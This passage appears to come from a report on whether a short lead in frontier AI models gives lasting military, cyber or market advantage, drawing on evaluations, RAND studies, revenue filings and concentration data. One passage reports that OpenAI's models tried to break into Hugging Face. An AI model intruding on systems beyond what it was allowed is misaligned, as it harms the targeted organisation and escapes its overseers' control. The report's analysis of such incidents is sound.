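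AI could therefore change air warfare a great deal by making large numbers of aircraft cheap, even if a small lead in AI models made very little difference. Once both sides' software can fly a drone to its target, the side with more factories has the advantage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a similar point about drones that armies assemble from commercial parts and guide with fairly simple models. If a drone that costs thousands of dollars can reliably destroy a vehicle worth millions, it hardly matters which country has the largest language model.

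This conclusion depends on the limit of about nine to one, which comes from a single case in 1945. If much better AI made each aircraft 100 times as lethal, the other side would need ten times as many aircraft, which it might not be able to build. A lead of a few months is unlikely to make aircraft that much more lethal.

Better AI helps both the side hiding its forces and the side trying to find them. It can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals to find an enemy, but it can also direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. The study calls systems that hide forces in these ways "fog of war machines". It argues that the hider can keep up with a finder that has far more resources, partly because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This argument is weaker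 than it sounds, because a problem can be NP-hard in general and still be easy to solve approximately in most cases that come up. The study's other argument, that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, is more convincing.

The researchers expect AI to leave the basic structure of command unchanged. Armies now use "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. Local decisions would still be necessary under a brilliant AI general, because a unit at the front knows things that headquarters doesn't, and the link between them may fail in wartime.

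According to the study, defenders have the most hope in cyber conflict. Attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders have to protect everything. If AI helps programmers write software with far fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit, although the defenders' own AI systems will be new targets.

Burdette and his co-authors call their assessment preliminary, and most of it is reasoning rather than measurement. They advise the American military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. An armed force could do all of this with a model a few months out of date.

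### From a released model to the front line

Armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a model than rivals take to match it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, US Army War College, 2026) compares three approaches to military AI and treats Ukraine as a separate wartime case.

| Approach | What it favours | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Oversight, testing, advanced technology | 5 to 10 years from concept to use | Few and expensive systems |
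| Russian | Low cost, testing in combat | Weeks for an upgrade | Unreliable systems, little oversight, dependence on smuggled parts |
| Chinese | Moving commercial AI into military use | No figure | Outsiders can infer it only from exercises and published doctrine |
| Ukrainian | Close work between engineers and soldiers | Weeks from commercial product to combat | Depends on a threat to the country's survival |

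The contrast in speed is partly misleading, because the Western figure is for a whole new programme and the Russian one is for improving an existing weapon. Western companies can also move faster outside normal procurement. German contractors, for example, send software updates to Ukraine in response to combat reports. A British minister wants to cut procurement from six years to two.

Ruzic's main example is Russia's Lancet, a drone that dives into its target and explodes. It costs $30,000 to $35,000, and public trackers had recorded about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but it keeps its failure rates secret. The targeting system uses smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers that could not run a frontier model.

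Ruzic concludes that limited resources forced Russia to make better choices than richer countries did, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that Russia improved a cheap weapon quickly. Ukraine adapted just as fast, and the war was still going on in early 2026. If each side can counter the other's improvements within weeks, a technical edge may disappear before it changes the course of the war.

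Much of this fighting also involved little AI. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, reported that human operators flew most drones in Ukraine by remote control, so jamming the connection made the drones useless. Drones that can steer themselves at the end of an attack avoid this problem. Ukraine's Bumblebee drones, which can do this, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Their software must run on the drone itself, so the best model in a distant data centre cannot replace it.

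The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls an American model lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for the military because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That doesn't quite follow. If both countries take three years, the one with the six-month lead still gets there six months earlier. What counts is

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

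If the United States develops a model six months before China but takes 24 months to put it into military use, and China takes 18, both will have it in use at the same time. If China takes 12 months, it will have the model in use six months earlier. Adoption times vary by years, so a difference in adoption time can easily outweigh a model lead of two to eight months.

The American Department of Defense has ordered its organisations to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release, Captain Kyle Dotterrer writes for West Point's Modern War Institute. If they manage it, the date a new model becomes available will matter more. But Dotterrer points out that ships, aircraft and forward bases may have poor connections or none, so a new model also has to fit on the hardware on site. An older open-weight model that runs on a ship might be more useful there than a better one that runs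 only in a data centre in Virginia.

A country can also have the best model without its military having full use of it. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks, according to The Cipher Brief. But talks with the Pentagon broke down after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's contract gave the Pentagon access only through the cloud, which rules out building the models into weapons or field equipment.

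Some of the people who will have to use these systems think adoption is the harder problem. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

### How a few months can look like all or nothing

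Cyberattacks are different because one success may be enough, and copies of the software can repeat it many times. The July 2026 results for Kimi K3 from UK AISI and CAISI are the clearest public example of how large a gap can look on this kind of task. On a score that gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack, Kimi K3 got 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. If only full control of the target counts, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, compared with 20 on the American side.

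The second result makes the gap look much larger, although both come from the same test. A model can have some ability and still score zero. If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

Each 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the difference between a 7% chance and the Americans' 49% is about 440 points. That is slightly less than the overall gap of 460 points that CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, which it estimated at about eight months. A lag of months could therefore produce a result of 20 to 0. This assumes the tasks are equally hard. If some are much easier, a model only eight months behind should have solved a few of them, so Kimi K3 may have been further behind in this skill.

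Long tasks exaggerate small differences in another way. The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models in earlier tests had done so in six or seven.

Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 93% of steps then completes the whole attack 10% of the time (0.93³² ≈ 0.10). A model that succeeds at 99% completes it 72% of the time, about seven times as often.

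Such a gap can also close quickly, because a small improvement per step has an equally large effect for the follower. According to Just Security, the security research firm Irregular found that frontier models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late that autumn. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, had reached only step 11 on the simulated network. UK AISI found earlier in 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability. If that lag holds, in about half a year a follower will be able to do a task that only the leader can do today. A large jump by the leader, like those of April 2026, would lengthen the lag.

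Neither test shows what would happen in a war. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure it could be breached. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. Military networks should be harder to attack, which would lower every model's success rate and could make it look even more as though some models can break in and others can't.

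### From breaking in to strategic effect

An attacker that gets into a network still has to do something useful there. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects on a conflict. Sulmeyer's explanation is that attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, to work around secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks.

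Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits this account. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in 2022, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated attacks took months to plan and thousands of hours of work, which made them hard to coordinate with an army on the move.

Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease mainly the shortage of experts. That would let a country attack many more targets at once, which could matter a great deal if the shortage is what has kept cyberattacks small. But ten times as many attacks aren't ten times as useful if commanders still can't predict which will work or how long the damage will last. For example, a general who needs a radar station disabled at a specific time may prefer a missile.

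The shortage of skilled hackers is easing for many countries and groups at once. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber ability much more widely available than the models of 2025 had. In their earlier study, AI had given people no statistically significant help with such tasks. This change matters more for smaller states with few skilled hackers than for the balance between the United States and China, which both have many. To gain a lasting advantage over a major rival, the leader would need agents that can do things the rival's experts can't do with slightly older agents.

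### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced an ability that might meet this standard. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

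Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. In its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to read once they had the means. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

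A country that could secretly read a rival's messages would have a military advantage. Part of that advantage would last even if the rival changed its codes six months later, because the country would still know what it had already read. It might have learned where the rival's submarines patrol, which officers disagree with their government, or how the rival plans to fight. It could also read old messages it had stored.

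But two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests neither could have counted on being alone for long. They haven't published exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the second was days or months behind the first. Both are American, so their discoveries don't show how soon a Chinese company could do the same. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work.

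The defenders are slow in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Poorer organisations will probably take longer. If a follower is six months behind and its targets need two years to change their codes, only the leader can read them for the first six months, and both can for the next 18. Slow defences make the discovery more damaging, but much of that damage would come after the follower had caught up.

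Computing power also matters. If an attack needs a very large number of chips, a follower might have the right model but too few chips to carry it out, and the leader's advantage would then come from its chips rather than its model.

### Defenders, leaks and nuclear weapons

A leader can use a new ability for defense rather than attack by giving its best model to defenders before rivals have anything comparable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that technology companies called for similar early action in an August 2026 letter about the "defenders' window". If defenders fix the flaws that a new model can find, a follower that gets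 an equally good model six months later will find fewer of them.

Publicly fixing a software flaw protects the leader's own country, but it also tends to protect its rivals, because China and the United States use much of the same commercial and open-source software. An intelligence agency that wants to keep using a flaw has to leave its own side exposed to anyone else who finds it. The shorter the leader expects its lead to be, the stronger the case for fixing the flaw.

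Defenders may not always need the best model. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face, which fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The defence was not clearly successful, since Insurance Journal later called the incident a hack and OpenAI said it could have acted sooner to prevent it. Still, the incident suggests that a weaker model can help a defender who knows the network and can shut parts of it down.

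Experts disagree about whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit in the near term, while RAND's four-competitions study suggests that defenders could come out ahead. Both could be right, because programmers can use AI to write safer software now, but organisations will keep running old software for years. Military equipment often stays in service for decades, so armed forces may be among the last to benefit from safer software.

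Secrets also leak. A leader can hide a new attack by not using it, but then gets nothing from it. Once it uses the attack, the victim may work out what happened, repair the damage and sometimes copy the method. Spies and departing employees can spread the knowledge even before the attack is used. An ability that can surprise an enemy only once is valuable at the start of a war but may be worth little a month later.

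Nuclear deterrence is the largest obstacle to turning such a surprise into dominance. A country that wants to disarm a nuclear rival has to find or disable almost every weapon. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it has only a 35% chance of finding them all. Even at 99% per submarine, it has a 10% chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine could destroy several cities.

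Small improvements in weapons seldom overcome this caution. A RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that marginally better capabilities rarely, if ever, cause deterrence to fail, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies work together. An AI lead might contribute to several at once, for example by helping to locate submarines, disrupt communications and intercept missiles. But each of these tasks would need its own sensors or weapons, and the leader would have to build most of them before it could use them together.

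### Wonder weapons and slower shifts

Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" and give a significant advantage to whoever had it first, according to The Washington Times (2025). Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd had described this danger a month earlier in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. One example would be a cyberattack that disabled a country's ability to retaliate.

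Mitre and Predd listed a slower shift in the balance of power as a separate problem. AI might change what makes countries strong by speeding up their science or making their industries more productive. They noted that being first to a breakthrough has mattered less than being able to adopt it, except in rare cases like nuclear weapons.

The slower route could still lead to a sudden change. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one first deployed, the science would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of its service. Submarines are hard to replace quickly, so a navy that noticed the danger five years late might have no good response.

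A six-month lead in models might give one country several extra years' worth of research. But the country would still have to build what it designed, and research can speed up much more than construction can. If it were laying a network of sensors across the Pacific, its rival would probably notice the ships and would have time to catch up on the science. Cyberweapons and codebreaking require far less construction, so a short lead is more likely to produce a sudden advantage in those areas.

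### The temptation to strike first

An edge that lasts only a few months puts pressure on the leader to use it. Whether the leader should attack depends on how much it would lose if the attack failed. Suppose that disarming a nuclear rival would be a gain of 50 for the leader, and that failure, followed by retaliation, would be a loss of 1,000. The leader should then attack only if its chance of success is above 1,000 ÷ 1,050, or about 95%. If the target has no nuclear weapons, and the gain is still 50 but the loss from failure is only 10, a chance of 17% is enough. A short-lived edge is therefore much more likely to encourage spying, sabotage or an attack on a weaker country than a first strike on a nuclear power.

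The follower might attack because it fears an abrupt breakthrough. Suppose the follower would lose 100 if it were at the leader's mercy, and could prevent this by wrecking the leader's data centres, at a loss of 30. It should then attack if it thinks the leader has more than a 30% chance of gaining and using a decisive advantage.

That chance only has to seem high to the follower. Its spies may hear that a company has a secret model with alarming abilities and have no way to tell a real breakthrough from a good benchmark score. The leader could reassure the follower by letting it inspect the model, but the inspection might reveal how to copy the model. So a small lead can be dangerous even if it brings no usable military advantage.

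These numbers are only illustrations, and real governments disagree on what such outcomes are worth. Instead of attacking, a follower can also harden its communications, disperse its missiles or build more submarines. These measures are usually safer than an attack, but they take time, so they work best against an advantage that the follower can see coming.

### Tests that would settle the matter

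For ordinary combat, an armed force could run the same exercise many times with identical units, giving one side the newest model and the other a model six months older. It could then add units to the side with the older model until the two were evenly matched. Where the square law holds, if that side needed 5% more units, the newer model made each unit about 10% better. If it needed 41% more, the newer model doubled each unit's quality, and a six-month lead would matter much more than the evidence from Ukraine suggests.

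Cyber tests would need active defenders with their own models. The most useful comparison would give attackers the newest model and defenders models that were zero, six and 12 months old. If attackers broke in only when the defenders' model was older, a lead would bring an advantage that defenders could remove by updating quickly. If attackers broke in even when the defenders' model was just as new, attackers in general would have the advantage, and the lead would matter less.

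Developers could tell governments when their models first found each serious weakness, without publishing the weaknesses themselves. Comparing these dates would show how long a leader can expect to be the only one who knows about a weakness. If different companies usually found the same weaknesses within weeks of each other, no one could base a strategy on keeping them secret. A gap of a year or more would give the leader time to act.

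Adoption is easier to measure. Armed forces could record the number of days between a model's release and its routine use by ordinary units. Pruet and colleagues propose two related measures for whole countries: how much useful AI output a country can produce continuously, and how quickly it could redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with more chips might still be slower to use them in a crisis.

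Governments would probably classify most of these results. Each side would then have to guess the other's abilities, and a follower that overestimated the leader might attack to prevent an advantage that doesn't exist.

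## Whether a better model wins the market

A slightly better AI model can take nearly all the sales if customers want the same things from a model and can easily switch suppliers, but it may take little more than half if their needs differ. In 2025 and 2026, a few companies made most of the sales, but the leader kept changing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet shown that leading in sales brings a lasting profit.

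### Why the best singer earns so much more

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce large differences in income. Quantity is a poor substitute for quality, since most people would rather hear one great singer than three fairly good ones. Records and broadcasts also let one performer reach a huge audience at little extra cost. The best singer can therefore sell to nearly everyone, leaving few customers for a singer who is almost as good.

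AI models fit this account only loosely. Ten attempts by a weaker model can sometimes replace one attempt by a better one, at least when a computer can check the answers, as it can for a program that comes with tests. Repeated attempts help less with work like legal briefs. And while a recording costs almost nothing to copy, every use of a model requires chips. A company with the best model and too few chips has to raise its prices or turn customers away, and some of those customers will go to the runner-up.

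The value of a better model also depends on the job. If the model raises the chance of winning a lawsuit by one percentage point, it is worth $10,000 to a client with $1 million at stake and $10 to a client with $1,000 at stake. The best model should therefore win the most valuable work first.

### A lead of ten cents

Economists often describe how customers divide between two sellers with a choice model:

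A's share ÷ B's share = exp(quality difference ÷ spread of tastes)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. The quality difference is how much more the average customer would pay for A's model, and the spread measures how much customers disagree about which model suits them.

Suppose A's model is worth 10 cents more per task than B's and both companies charge the same price. If the spread is 2 cents, the ratio is exp(5), or about 148, and A gets 99% of the market. If the spread is 20 cents, the ratio is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and A gets 62%. With nine rivals as good as B instead of one, A would still have 94% with the 2-cent spread but only 15% with the 20-cent spread.

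In practice the companies would not charge the same price, because A could charge more for a better model. The next table covers the case where both companies have the same running costs, every customer buys from one of them, and each sets the price that earns it the most profit, given the other's price. The margin is the price minus the running cost.

| | Spread of 2 cents | Spread of 20 cents |
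|---|---|---|
| A's share at equal prices | 99% | 62% |
| A's share when both choose their prices | 80% | 54% |
| A's margin on each task it sells | 9.8 cents | 43.6 cents |
| B's margin on each task it sells | 2.5 cents | 36.9 cents |
| A's profit, averaged over all tasks in the market | 7.8 cents | 23.6 cents |
| B's profit, averaged over all tasks in the market | 0.5 cents | 16.9 cents |

When customers' tastes are similar, A earns 15 times as much as B, but its margin is only about as large as its lead. If B catches up, both have margins of 4 cents. When tastes vary, A's lead gives it a much smaller advantage over B, but both companies make good money because each has customers who prefer its model.

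Suppose the research needed to stay at the frontier costs each company the equivalent of 5 cents for every task in the market. With a spread of 2 cents, A makes 2.8 cents and B loses 4.5 cents. If B catches up, both lose money. Such a market can pay for only one frontier developer, which makes it a natural monopoly. With a spread of 20 cents, both can make a profit after paying for research.

### Why the market might tip later

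A market tips when one seller's lead itself starts to attract customers, until most rivals give up. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a strong tendency toward tipping and thought the most advanced developers might need to be regulated like public utilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which built its products on OpenAI's models, had another 30%.

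By the time Korinek and Vipra published *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a revision of their paper from a year earlier, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. They called the competition fierce and cited observers who thought prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three on the voting site Arena 17 months after its founding. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, although voters preferred its best model to the fourth-ranked one only 58% of the time.

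Korinek and Vipra kept their theory of how the market could concentrate, because the causes it identified remained. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. If the cost of competing keeps tripling while the market stays the same size, the market can support fewer and fewer companies. But the market was growing too, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than the costs.

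AI also has economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve several kinds of customer more cheaply than several specialised companies could. The same model can correct a contract, plan a holiday and find a bug in a program, so its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses. A company that sells only a contract checker has to recover the whole cost from lawyers.

Network effects and user data helped companies like Facebook dominate, but both forces are weaker for AI models. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is useless without other people. User data helps improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider it the main source of quality. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can even favour a company that is behind if each extra batch helps less than the last.

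Korinek and Vipra also point out that markets for digital platforms often went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors funded those losses because they hoped to own a survivor. So the low prices and frequent changes of leader in the 2025 data don't rule out that the market will tip later.

### What buyers did in 2025

The best public evidence on business customers comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* combines price and usage data from OpenRouter with records of companies that rented models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both sources cover models that customers build into their own software, not chatbot subscriptions. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, using only the OpenRouter data.

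The leader on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic had half of all usage, measured in tokens, early in the year. Google overtook it with a little over 40% around the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share in late August with a model for programmers. None of the ten most popular models in December existed in February. Together they had about 30% of usage in September and about 60% in December.

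New models didn't always take customers from rivals, though. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any usage. In the choice model, the spread of tastes looks small between two versions of Claude and much larger between Claude and its competitors.

Many customers also get good enough results from weaker models, so a small lead at the frontier is worth little to them. On the index that Demirer and colleagues used, the best model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used the most capable models on average, and translators used the least capable.

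A model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. *KI ist anders*, by asator, quotes a comparison from the journal version in which this price fell far faster than that of computer storage, internet traffic or genome sequencing. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. A developer could keep charging about the same only if its models kept up, because the price of an unimproved model would have collapsed.

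### Why cheap models don't win more customers

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. If customers cared only about that score and the price, open-weight models should have won easily, but on OpenRouter their share of tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and then fell back to 25% in December. (The introduction to the paper says that the share stayed below 30%, but the weekly figures later in the paper show the August peak.)

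Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025), who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models handled 80% of tokens at six times the average price of open ones, which implies that closed models received about 96% of the spending. Open-weight models can therefore hold down prices across the market while earning their developers very little.

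Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may prefer closed models because of brand, privacy or support. The first explanation is plausible because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The second has some support because companies charge very different prices to run the same open-weight model, and a company that cuts its price by 1% gains only about 1.1% more usage. If customers don't all choose the cheapest seller of an identical model, a developer can't expect to win every customer by offering an equally good model at a lower price.

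OpenRouter is not typical of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of all paid use of language models, and Demirer and colleagues say its customers are mostly young software companies.

The Azure records cover more established companies. Slightly more than half of them used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most of those that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them, so they seem to have had a main supplier and experimented with others. Nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the records can show a company switching between OpenAI models but provide little evidence of how readily it would leave OpenAI.

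### An index that fell by half

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares:

HHI = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of sellers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal sellers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) calculated that the index for language models sold by the token fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is equivalent to going from about two equal sellers to about five.

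OpenAI accounts for most of the fall. Its estimated share dropped from 65% to 34%, which alone lowered the index by about 3,100 points, though its rivals' growth offset part of that. DeepSeek grew from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies together still had 81%, down from about 95%.

Du had no sales figures and estimated the market shares from proxies. The paper gives individual shares only for OpenAI and DeepSeek, so readers can't recalculate the index. The exact values deserve little confidence, and data from OpenRouter only partly support the downward trend. Demirer and colleagues found that concentration on OpenRouter was roughly stable during 2025, while the leaderboard study by Raman and colleagues, described earlier, found usage becoming less concentrated between January 2025 and August 2026.

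The paper calls the market now only "moderately concentrated", because 2,086 is below the old American threshold of 2,500. The 2023 merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800, so the market is still highly concentrated by the current standard. Du's suggestion that competition is correcting itself and that regulators can wait therefore depends on a trend that could reverse.

Individual uses are more concentrated than the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI on OpenRouter for each kind of work. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, roughly the range for two or three equal sellers, and translation scored close to 8,000. Different companies led in different uses, so the overall market looked more competitive. A hospital choosing a model for health questions may therefore have fewer serious options than one would expect from the overall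 HHI.

### From second place to first in a year

The revenue data are more recent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Some of the older figures in this table were calculated from growth rates the companies gave.

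| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion | 27% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 63% |

The table leaves out Google, xAI and the Chinese developers, so its figures are not market shares. The two companies also count revenue differently, which makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), Anthropic includes everything customers pay its cloud partners for its models, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some partner sales. If a cloud company sells $100 worth of Claude and keeps $20, Anthropic records $100, whereas OpenAI might record $80 for a similar sale.

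Even so, OpenAI lost the lead in one year, despite starting with the famous brand, the most users and nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. That counts against the idea that an early leader in this market is safe. The speed of the change also shows how much a company can gain when customers prefer its model for valuable work.

Anthropic's share of the combined revenue then stopped rising. OpenAI released new models, cut prices and put more effort into agents, and its revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in three months, from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and now makes up half of its total. If the market had tipped towards Anthropic in the spring, OpenAI should have found it much harder to win business customers in the summer.

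### The price of being best at coding

A small lead in quality has paid off most in programming. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic receives 54% of business spending on AI coding, and attributes this more to its programming tool, Claude Code, than to its benchmark scores. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

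Programmers have good reason to pay more for a better model. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and the better model avoids one extra mistake a day that would take half an hour to fix, it is worth an extra $50 a day, which buys many tokens. Across all uses, Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on their 100-point quality index was associated with a price about 4% higher. At that rate, a model ten points better costs nearly 50% more.

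The premium for any particular ability doesn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026 and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol matched Astra on difficult software tasks at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI undercut its own best model within a month, presumably because a rival would otherwise have done it.

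The premium tends to return when a stronger model comes out. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model. A few months later, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55, but OpenAI then introduced the stronger o3 at $10. Du concludes that such premiums reflect temporary market power rather than higher costs. Du may be right, but the comparison uses only one reasoning model per quarter, and DeepSeek might have priced its model unusually low to attract attention.

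Cheap alternatives put the most pressure on the middle of the market. The economist Alex Smolin, interviewed in TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), expects customers with low-value tasks to take the cheap open models and those with high-value tasks to stay with the premium ones. A company with a premium model should therefore cut prices mainly for the customers in between. He also argues that per-token prices without subscriptions or volume discounts suggest developers were putting growth ahead of profit.

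Even Anthropic, the leader in sales, has to compete on price. Its prospectus says that price cuts on new models and discounts for particular customers reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, though revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

### Leading in sales and making money

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed computing power that it had rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than power under long contracts. The company also counted $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without such charges and payments to staff in shares, it would have made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. (The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors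 can convert into shares, whose value had risen.)

The leader in sales roughly breaks even, and its most expensive problem is that it doesn't have enough chips to meet demand. It has to rent more at short notice as usage grows, whereas Rosen's singer could reach more listeners at little extra cost.

OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from its operations in the same quarter, more than its revenue. That doesn't prove that second place is unprofitable. OpenAI serves 1.2 billion people a week, and fewer than one in ten of them pay. It could probably reduce its losses by giving free users less, but it would then lose some future subscribers and some of its advertising audience.

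Staying in the contest is getting more expensive for both companies. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, so the company needs to keep growing or raising money just to meet next year's payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

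These commitments could help Anthropic get chips more cheaply than smaller rivals can, which is one way revenue can reinforce a lead. They could also ruin Anthropic, because a company that has promised to pay for ten years of computing power is in trouble if a competitor halves its prices in the second year.

A company makes a lasting profit only if each model earns back its cost before rivals match it. Suppose having the best model earns a company $1 billion a month more than having an ordinary good one. If rivals need four months to catch up, the lead is worth $4 billion. If getting that lead costs $5 billion in extra research, the company loses money each time it comes first. The company may still do better by continuing, because if it stopped, it would soon be selling an old model at a small fraction of the price. Customers would gain most from such a contest, whichever company was ahead.

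### Who gets paid whichever model wins

Chip makers and cloud companies can profit from this contest without having the best model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. All the leading model developers they discuss bought from Nvidia, which had almost no competition while the developers were cutting prices to take customers from one another.

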